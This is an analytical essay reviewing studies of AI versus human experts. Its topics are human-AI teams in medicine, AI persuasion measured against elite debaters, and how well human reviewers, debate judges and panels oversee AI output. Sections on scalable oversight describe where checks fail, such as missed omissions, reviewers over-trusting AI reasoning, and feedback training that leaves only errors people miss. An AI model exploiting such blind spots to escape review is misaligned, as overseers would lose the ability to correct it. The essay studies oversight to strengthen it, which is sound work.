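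If each person is right with probability p, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are independent, the tree's accuracy is

pa + p²(1 − a) + (1 − p)ap

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The others cover disagreements that the second person settles correctly. If each person is right 70% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is right about 87% of the time. That is much better than the 78% from giving advice to the expert, but slightly worse than the AI alone.

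The tree beats the AI only if cases where both people are right and the AI is wrong are more common than cases where both people are wrong and the AI is right. If each person is right with probability p and the AI with probability a, this means p²(1 − a) must be greater than (1 − p)²a. To improve on an AI that is right 90% of the time, each person must be right more than 75% of the time. For an AI that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is 91%.

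Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on their ten datasets. The tree was more accurate on all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall. It needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases. The gain was largest when the first person was weak, and larger when the second was strong. A hospital could therefore have junior doctors answer first and use senior doctors only for disagreements.

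The first person and the AI disagreed in roughly 34 of every 100 cases, with the AI right in 21 and wrong in 13. Based on the average rates for each method, people with advice were right in about 17 or 18 of those 34 cases, and the tree was right in about 21. Always siding with the AI would also have been right in 21, so the tree's advantage over advice doesn't show that the tree was generally better than the AI alone, although it was on some tasks.

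Adding explanations to the AI's advice didn't remove the tree's advantage either. The tree did better than advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and worse in three. All three involved spotting fake hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance and so couldn't be relied on as tie-breakers to pick the AI's answer when it was correct.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), an earlier analysis, compared the method with a majority vote of people. The tree was up to ten percentage points more accurate and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements. Both analyses simulated the tree by pairing answers that people had already given. In a real clinic, a second doctor would know that she was seeing a case because of a disagreement, and might treat it differently. The AI systems in the data were also old or simple, such as one that judged hotel reviews from word counts.

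### Adding an AI to a group of doctors

A diagnosis has too many possible answers for a simple tie-break, so *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined ranked lists of diagnoses. The lists covered 2,133 written cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, the platform behind the earlier study of pooled doctors. Software first matched different names for the same disease. Each diagnosis then earned points for its place on a list, with half as many for second place as for first. The researchers gave more weight to lists from more accurate sources, setting the weights on cases they didn't use for scoring.

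Groups that mixed doctors with AI models beat individual doctors, individual models, groups of doctors and groups of models. The mixed groups showed complementarity even though four of the five models were better than the average doctor, a situation in which humans advised by AI usually did worse than the AI alone. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors also helped more than adding another doctor.

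The doctors were useful because they made different mistakes from the models. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor included it 30% to 38% of the time, depending on the model. A doctor could contribute without recognising which of the AI's answers were wrong, because the scoring rule combined the lists.

The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and a current model would probably leave fewer errors for doctors to correct. If its remaining errors are on cases that doctors also get wrong, adding doctors will no longer help. Researchers could check this by running new models on the same cases, without collecting new answers from doctors.

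### Champion debaters coached by the AI that beat them

Another way to strengthen a human comparator with AI is to train experts on it and then have them work without it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues did this as the last of several steps in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which makes the study an unusually good test of how much the choice of people matters. The researchers, mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, first released the study in June 2026.

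Members of the public rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically took 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether they were talking to an AI. The researchers measured persuasion as how much more these participants' opinions changed than those of people who chatted about something non-political.

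The weakest comparator was a group of 132 ordinary online workers. The second was a group of 87 top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The researchers then recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They could also earn a bonus for each conversation, based on how they did relative to the AI.

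Finally, 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could question the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person's opinion. They could also pick any point in a past conversation and see what the AI would have written there.

| Human comparator | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
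|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Selecting and preparing better people halved the AI's lead but did not eliminate it. After coaching, the debaters made about 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their results improved by only about one point, which could have been chance. Compared only with the AI's results in the same round of testing, they trailed by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 after.

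Comparing the AI with the best individual wouldn't have changed the result. The highest estimate for any of the 275 people in those four groups was 9.9 points, while the AI averaged 13.9. These estimates allow for luck by pulling each person's result toward their group's average. Without that adjustment, a few people did better than the AI, but no more than would be expected by chance.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers limited it to about the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. Under these limits, it was level with the coached group, with a margin of error of less than two points either way, and it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group was better than the number of accurate claims did, so the AI seems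 to have won by saying more rather than by making better points.

Whether the slower AI is the fairer opponent depends on the question. For a political campaign choosing between AI and debaters, the 4.1-point lead is the relevant result, because the campaign would let its AI write at full speed. The tie is more relevant to whether AI has better judgement about what to say. The chat software also held people back by preventing them from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply.

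Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did no better than the tournament winners, despite having had a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Most of the change in opinions faded within months, leaving 1.9 points for the AI and 0.4 for the human persuaders. In a separate test, canvassers and the AI asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised about 21 pence more per person than a non-political chat did, and the canvassers raised about 7 pence more. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

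The coached debaters are a very strong comparator, but an unaided one, because they couldn't use AI during the conversations. A debater allowed to send the AI's messages could match it by passing them on unchanged. It is unclear whether editing those messages would make them more persuasive or only slow the debater down.

### The dispute over AI and AI-assisted doctors

In August 2026, the medical journal *JAMA* published an article comparing autonomous AI with doctors who use AI. The article, by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla and others, asks in its title whether autonomous AI will exceed "AI-physicians" as the best medical care. MATR's *AI Has Human Doctors Asking* (2026) describes their answer as an emphatic yes.

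According to 凤凰网, they argue that AI already outperforms doctors at five basic tasks, including diagnosis and managing chronic disease. They expect the gap to widen as AI improves and doctors who rely on it lose their skills, so that a doctor working with the AI would make its care worse. Emanuel says this is a prediction for four years ahead, and the title of his later opinion piece, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030*, limits the claim to some tasks.

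The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, disputes the evidence. 凤凰网 reports that its chief executive, John Whyte, objects that some of the cited studies were simulations instead of blinded trials and that some contradict the article's conclusion. He points to a 2026 study in which most patients struggled to get the medical advice they needed from a chatbot. *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026) describes a new framework in which the AMA insists that doctors remain central to patient care.

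Emanuel and his co-author Abe Baker-Butler defended the article in a reply on the blog of Robert Wachter, a doctor who had criticised it (Wachter 2026, *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*). They say the people in the chatbot study were describing someone else's illness. One participant described "the worst headache of their life" as a bad headache. A real patient might well have been clearer, but real patients also leave things out, so the study is still evidence about autonomous AI, though weak.

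Their best counterexample is a study of 461 real visits. An AI questioned each patient online and recommended treatment, and a doctor who could see its recommendations then treated the patient. The doctors' recommendations were worse than the AI's. This study is a better answer to the objection about simulations than any trial on written cases. But some of these doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations, in which case they effectively worked unaided.

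The evidence on teams supports part of each position. When AI is better than the doctor and the doctor has the final say, the team often does worse than the AI alone, as the *JAMA* paper says. But Zöller and colleagues found that adding doctors improved the AI's diagnoses when software combined the answers. The prediction therefore holds only if AI becomes so good that doctors' independent answers no longer help, or if hospitals keep using AI only as an adviser. The first condition is plausible by 2030 for diagnosis from written records, given how fast models have improved, but these studies can't show that it will happen.

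Wachter agrees that AI will often beat doctors when someone has already gathered the facts, and he expects it to learn to gather them itself. But he disagrees about what follows, because doctors do more for patients than diagnose and choose treatments, and he thinks patients will still value that other work. A test of diagnostic accuracy can't show whether he is right, whichever doctors the AI is compared with.

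Other researchers still prefer to compare AI with people who don't use it. Peter Brodeur, who led the Boston study of emergency patients, says that "humans should be the ultimate baseline", Reason reports. This works for tracking AI's progress, since a doctor's unaided score doesn't jump whenever a company releases a new model. It is less useful to a hospital whose doctors already have a chatbot. Emanuel and Baker-Butler compare autonomous cars with human drivers who have automatic safety features, much as Morris and colleagues recommended in 2023. By the same reasoning, an unaided doctor is no longer the realistic alternative to AI at that hospital.

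### What an assisted baseline measures and hides

Comparing an AI with an expert who uses the same AI shows what the expert adds. If the AI scores 90 alone and the expert scores 93 with it, the expert adds three points, and an employer can ask whether they are worth the expert's salary. If the expert scores 85 with the AI, her involvement lowers the score by five points, and the employer should change how the two work together or let the AI work alone.

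A comparison between AI alone and experts using AI needs the same model on both sides. The doctors who used GPT-4 in the management trial averaged 43%, and o1 alone later scored 89% on written cases of the same kind. Comparing those scores mixes the effect of removing the doctor with the effect of using a newer model. Doctors using o1 might have scored above or below 89%.

An expert's score with AI help doesn't show how good the expert is alone. Suppose one doctor scores 85 unaided and 92 with an AI that scores 90 by itself, while another scores 50 unaided and gets 90 by copying the AI's answers. Their scores with AI differ by only two points, although their unaided scores differ by 35. That difference in unaided skill matters when the AI system fails, when it can't handle a patient's problem, or when the hospital needs someone who can recognize a wrong answer.

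Assisted scores can also hide a decline in unaided skill. If the stronger doctor came to rely on the AI and her unaided score fell from 85 to 50, her assisted score might drop by only two points, or even rise if the AI improved in the meantime. A hospital would miss the decline unless it periodically tested her without the AI, on cases she hadn't already seen the AI solve.

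## Which comparison shows whether people can still oversee AI

A hospital that tests its doctors without AI learns whether they could still treat patients by themselves, but not whether they would notice the AI's mistakes. Noticing them is the job of an overseer, the person or organisation that checks the AI's work and can reject or correct it.

Whether people can oversee AI depends on the strongest checking body that anyone could assemble, such as a panel of experts with plenty of time, good tools and other AI systems they have reason to trust. Whether oversight is happening is a separate question, and the answer depends on who has the job of reviewing and how many minutes they spend on each case. Errors that some people can see may still go uncorrected for years. Arbital points out that a company's share price often rises as soon as it dismisses its chief executive or abandons another mistake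 that many investors had long recognised. The mistake continued because the investors couldn't make money by correcting it.

An AI that outscores the median expert may still be one that people can oversee, or it may not. The median expert is one person working alone, who is weaker than the strongest group of people and may not be the person assigned to oversee the AI. The score also measures how well that expert does the task, and people can be better or worse at checking work than at doing it. An editor who could never have written a novel can still notice that a character's eyes change colour. A good lawyer who has to approve forty drafts before lunch may miss an error she would never have made herself.

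### A reviewer who can't fix the errors she finds

Suppose an AI answers 1,000 questions and gets 950 right. A reviewer flags 20 of its 50 errors, but also 95 of its correct answers. When she answers such questions herself, she is right 80% of the time.

If she replaces all 115 flagged answers with her own, 92 of the new answers are right. With the 855 correct answers she left alone, the total is 947, three fewer than before she started. If she instead sends the flagged questions to a panel that is right 95% of the time, the panel gets about 109 right and the total rises to about 964.

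| What happens to the 115 flagged answers | Correct answers out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The AI's answers stand | 950 |
| The reviewer's own answers replace them | 947 |
| The panel's answers replace them | about 964 |

If the panel answered all 1,000 questions itself, it would get 950 right, the same as the AI. The improvement therefore depends on the reviewer's flags, even though she is the least accurate of the three. The answers she flags are wrong 17% of the time, compared with 3% for those she passes. Replacing the flagged answers helps as long as the panel gets more than 83% of those questions right. It would still help a little if those questions were unusually hard and the panel's accuracy on them fell to 85%.

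The figures that matter for her job are the share of errors she flags (40%) and the share of correct answers she flags (10%). Her 80% score on the task doesn't determine either figure. A colleague who scored 90% on the task but trusted the AI and flagged only two of its 50 errors would be a worse overseer despite being better at the task.

The same arithmetic shows when checking doesn't help. If the reviewer flagged a tenth of the answers at random, the panel would on average receive five errors and 95 correct answers. It would get 95 of the 100 right, so the total would stay at 950. A checking body has no good reason to change the answers of an AI that is epistemically efficient relative to it, so we can't expect its review to improve them, however long it takes.

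Arbital's account of efficiency covers human institutions as well as individuals, so we should compare the AI with the reviewer and the panel together. The AI in the example may well be efficient relative to the reviewer alone, since the answers she substitutes are less reliable than the ones she flags, but it isn't efficient relative to the reviewer and panel combined.

### How many errors the assigned reviewers catch

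The reviewer's rates in the example are realistic. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and asked experts to check them. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Noticing an error often didn't change what they did next. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right.

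Doctors did slightly worse in a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and that four of the drafts contained errors. Epocrates reports that 13 to 15 of the 20 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe, so a hospital that relied on their opinion would have overestimated how well the checking worked.

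Human review can be much more effective. *For the record*, a review of research on automatic note-taking in healthcare, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people corrected notes made by speech recognition. A clinician who has just seen the patient knows what the note should contain, so correcting it is probably easier than checking a reply against a long medical record.

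Some errors can't be noticed by reading an AI's draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on legal AI, distinguishes an invented citation, which a lawyer can look up, from a binding precedent that the draft never mentions. To find the missing precedent, the lawyer has to redo the research, so checking the draft takes as much work as doing the research without AI. Checking can even take longer. C4TBH's *AI drafted patient portal messages increase physician editing time* reports that Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 messages between patients and doctors and found that editing an AI's draft could take a doctor longer than writing the reply from scratch.

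People may find omissions about as well as they find factual errors. The doctors studied by Biro and colleagues caught between a quarter and a third of each, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), though this evidence is thin because it comes from only four faulty drafts. AI checkers do seem to have particular trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI systems. The best system caught 71, the worst 30 and all of them together 93. The seven that none of them caught were all passages Litvak had deleted. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged nearly everything could have scored well.

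AI help improves checking when the reviewer knows exactly what to look for. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested reviewers of debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded. They checked specific requirements, such as the date of the last payment and the debtor's address. With an AI assistant that cited its sources, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points and they spent over 25% less time on each requirement.

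### Novices, an AI and the experts above it

Scalable oversight is the supervision of AI systems that may outperform their supervisors. It is hard to study because if the AI is better than everyone, nobody can check the supervisors' work. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried to get around this problem with sandwiching, a method Cotra had proposed a year earlier. They chose tasks on which they expected an AI to be better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants did the tasks using the AI, without any expert help, and the researchers scored their answers against an existing answer key.

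One task used specialised exam questions, and the other used questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that left too little time to read them. Four participants per task answered 100 questions alone and a different 100 with a chatbot's help. Bowman and colleagues also combined the four participants' answers in a vote weighted by confidence.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Timed reading |
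|---|---|---|
| Participants alone, average | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Participants alone, combined | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| AI alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Participants with AI, average | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Participants with AI, combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

On the exam questions, the AI scored eight points higher than the average participant, the same as the four combined, and ten points lower than similar people who used it. So people who were worse than the AI at the task could still correct it. They learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They also restarted the conversation and asked about each answer choice separately, to check whether it contradicted itself.

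Bowman and colleagues hired five people for each of two tasks but excluded one person from each group, because those two beat the AI without help, scoring 84% and 89%. That was reasonable in an experiment about supervisors who know less than the AI. But an organisation assembling the strongest possible group to check an AI's work would want those two people first.

The participants had an advantage over real overseers because they saw the correct answer after every question. Even so, the combined answers to exam questions were wrong 19% of the time when given with the highest possible confidence. The expert score of 90% was an estimate of what a committee of specialists would achieve, and no committee had taken the test. The chatbot was also far weaker than today's. Sandwiching needs a task on which experts still beat the AI, and such tasks have become much harder to find since 2022.

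### AI critics and the contractors they beat

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) compared people and AI directly on finding errors. They trained CriticGPT, an OpenAI model based on GPT-4, to point out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. The human reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' experience in Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each example and could run the code and consult manuals.

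CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. The people who planted the bugs had been asked to choose ones that an AI critic sometimes missed, which should have made the test harder for the AI. The contractors came from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, so the result is good evidence about the oversight OpenAI had, but weak evidence about the oversight it could have had. McAleese and colleagues write that it is "surely possible" to find people who would do better than the models. They attribute the contractors' results mostly to short reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. A company could fix both by hiring specialists and asking for longer reviews.

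Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In terms of the invented example, they flagged a smaller share of the correct work without catching a larger share of the errors.

### Choosing which cases people see

A less accurate person can also improve an AI's answers without flagging anything, if the AI's uncertainty determines which cases the person sees. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by AI. An AI fact-checker judged up to 50 times whether each sentence was accurate, and the researchers treated more agreement among its verdicts as higher confidence.

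The AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several online workers. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the workers' answers for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. When the workers could also see the web pages and quotations the AI had found, the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%.

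Showing workers more of the AI's work was less useful than showing them only the quotations. When workers saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Once the workers had more practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than giving them no help.

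A larger study that Jain also helped to lead, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), found the same problem on tasks closer to AI safety, such as recognising when a model is lying or when an AI agent's plan is dangerous. It collected judgements from 416 online workers on 3,957 items. Groups of three workers were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet on 65.3%. Claude is slightly better by the usual comparison, but the workers were right on 36.7% of the items it got wrong.

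When workers were shown the AI's three best answers in random order, their overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were right on only 20.6% of the AI's errors. With a different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, the figure fell similarly, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the test of lying models, when the AI's first choice was wrong but another of the three was right, only 11% of the workers who picked from the list chose the right answer. Workers' accuracy at recognising dangerous plans also fell, from 89.7% to 81.2% with one kind of help and to 84.9% with the other. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't prove that the help caused the change.

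If someone could always tell whether to believe the workers or Claude, the two together would be right 78.0% of the time. That figure overstates the potential somewhat, because on a yes-or-no question random guessing would be right on half of the AI's errors. None of the methods Shi and colleagues tried for choosing between the two answers reliably came close. Across 260 set-ups, even the best method for each one averaged 0.3 points below the better source alone. The AI's confidence was a weak guide to its errors on these tasks, but a fairly good one on Jain and colleagues' fact-checking task.

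### What judges gain from a debate

Debate is another proposed method, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. Its proponents hope that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people who weren't experts on the topics, such as the safety of "mirror life". About half of the judges began with a mistaken view of their topic.

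People who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 41.3% correct to 57.6%. People who questioned a single AI that argued for one answer went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Part of the gain from debate could have come from guessing, because there were only two answers to choose from. If the debate had confused everyone into guessing, their accuracy would still have risen to about 50%.

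Pooling the judges' answers helped more. The accuracy of a confidence-weighted vote rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, while letting judges discuss the case afterwards brought no further gain. The most confident 28% of individual judgements were right 75% of the time, so an organisation could accept those and send the rest to better-qualified people, as in the invented example. But the pooled vote was still wrong on about a third of the questions, which is far from reliable oversight.

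People improved more than the AI judges, but most of the AI judges were far more accurate to begin with, so the paper's title could mislead readers into thinking that people are better judges. Without instructions to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 went from 85% to 90%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a smaller difference between people and AI judges on claims about COVID-19. People judging debates were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges imitating people with various backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time. A test of whether oversight is possible should probably include AI judges as well as people.

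Success with today's debaters may not last. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), Engels and colleagues tested debate and other oversight methods on four games, including one about hidden flaws in code. At any given gap in ability between overseer and AI, debate worked best, but every method worked less often as the AI became stronger.

### The best and worst reviewers of 82 scientific papers

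Scientific journals already rely on small panels of experts to find errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared these experts with AI on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging whether each of 2,960 criticisms was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. Each paper usually had about three official reviewers, and the scientists also named the best and worst of them.

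| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 beat the best human reviewer on the combined standard, although more of its criticisms were wrong. The other two models did not differ significantly from the best human.

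The instructions may have favoured the AI systems by limiting them to five criticisms per paper, while the human reviews averaged nearly nine. Kim and colleagues describe this limit as a stricter test for AI, but a reviewer who lists only the five most important problems leaves out the minor ones that lower the average. By number rather than percentage, the best human reviewers were ahead, with 544 ratings that met all three standards to GPT-5.2's 259. An author might prefer the AI for a short list of serious problems and a human reviewer for finding as many problems as possible.

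Nobody knows how many faults each paper had, so neither figure gives the share that a reviewer caught. Litvak planted the errors, so their number was known, but tested no people. A study that gave journal reviewers and AI systems papers with the same planted errors, and counted false alarms, would be more useful for judging oversight.

Kim and colleagues found that two AI systems made the same criticism of the same part of a paper in 21% of comparisons, while two people did so in only 3%. Three AI reviewers together raised less than half of the human reviewers' specific points, and about a quarter of the AI systems' points were ones no human had raised. Shi and colleagues similarly found that Claude's errors overlapped more with Gemini's than with people's. The strongest group of checkers available now therefore probably includes both people and AI, and a second AI is a poor substitute for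 the people in it.

### When the graders fall behind

All these studies needed someone who knew the right answer. In the blog essay *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim argues that human graders lose the ability to rank AI systems once the systems surpass them. In 1970, grandmasters could have ranked chess programs roughly correctly by grading their moves. By the late 1990s, the moves grandmasters preferred weren't always the ones that won, and a decade later their grades would have been meaningless. A grandmaster who played one of these programs might not have been able to tell whether it was slightly or enormously better than the best humans.

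Chess programs can play one another, so ranking them doesn't require grandmasters' opinions. Medicine has no such contest, and an answer key written by doctors, like one written by lawyers, can't be used to identify answers better than those of the people who wrote it. If an AI recommends an unusual treatment that would work better than the standard one, doctors will reject it, and no one will learn that it was better.

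Manheim's argument is about people's ability to rank, which they can lose while still catching some errors. Manheim also acknowledges exceptions. People can count car accidents, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language, even if no mathematician could have found it. Someone still has to confirm that the proof is about the intended problem, but that is much easier than finding the proof.

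When AI writes mathematics in ordinary prose, checking it takes more people and more time. OpenAI announced ten mathematical results on 1 August 2026. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined what formal checks and outside mathematicians had established by September. Other mathematicians had independently reused the proof method from one result. For another, they had confirmed that a well-known conjecture by Alain Connes is false, but hadn't reproduced OpenAI's stronger result.

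OpenAI's mathematics also shows that a company's actual review can fall well short of what is possible. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI proof checker used outside the company, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. OpenAI's internal review had missed all of these mistakes, which experts confirmed, though the main conclusions survived correction. Repeated checks with similar tools can also miss errors. The same source describes a draft proof of another conjecture that passed twelve rounds of checking by Claude and OpenAI models before OSVerify found an error in it.

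Tests of AI checkers also depend on experts' answer keys. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), the key was a list of errors that mathematicians had found in AI-written proofs, and an AI checker caught 66% of those errors.

Real outcomes avoid the need for graders, but they arrive late and only after someone has acted on the AI's advice. A doctor who rejects a treatment never sees whether it would have worked, unless researchers run a trial in which some patients receive it. Outcomes are also better evidence of an AI's average performance than of whether it is right in the case under review. Average performance is enough to judge a system that reads thousands of scans a week, but it doesn't help with a decision that people make once and can't reverse.

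According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), training on human feedback rewards work that looks right to people, so the errors that survive tend to be ones people miss. Suppose developers train the AI in the invented example until it no longer makes the 20 errors the reviewer caught, so that it gets 970 answers right. If she still flags a tenth of the correct answers, she sends the panel 97 answers, all of them correct. The panel gets about five of these wrong, and the total falls to 965. The AI has become more accurate, but the review process that used to add 14 correct answers now removes about five.

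### The best institution or the people on duty

There is a good argument for judging oversight by the best assisted institution. If no panel can find an AI's errors, even with all the time and help it wants, hiring more reviewers won't solve the problem; otherwise, the problem is one of money and organisation. A government deciding whether to permit a system that people might be unable to supervise needs to know which problem it faces. It can't learn this from a test of hurried contractors, because they might have missed errors only for lack of time.

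The objection is that such a test makes oversight look better than it is, because organisations rarely use the group of reviewers that passed it. Checking 1,000 outputs for five minutes each takes 83 hours. In the invented example, having three panel members each spend half an hour on every flagged answer would take another 173 hours of expert time. Few employers will pay for this every day when they bought the AI to save labour. A developer could truthfully say that experts can catch its system's errors, even if the doctor who receives the system's drafts sends them on without reading them.

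The objection seems right about most current uses of AI, and the doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues are a fair example of the problem it raises. But it doesn't justify dropping the stronger test, which is the only one that could show that oversight has become impossible. The two tests answer different questions, so it is a mistake to use a result from one to answer the other's question.

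An organisation can run both comparisons on the same cases. It could plant 50 known errors in its reviewers' normal workload, without telling them which cases to suspect, and give those cases to the best panel it can assemble. If the reviewers catch 20 errors and the panel catches 45, better staffing could catch up to 25 more, and the remaining five are beyond anyone the organisation can find. It should also count false alarms. A serious weakness of this method is that planted errors differ from the mistakes AI makes by itself, as McAleese and colleagues noticed in their own experiment. People can plant only the errors they can think of, so both scores will probably be too high for an AI that makes mistakes no person would have thought of.
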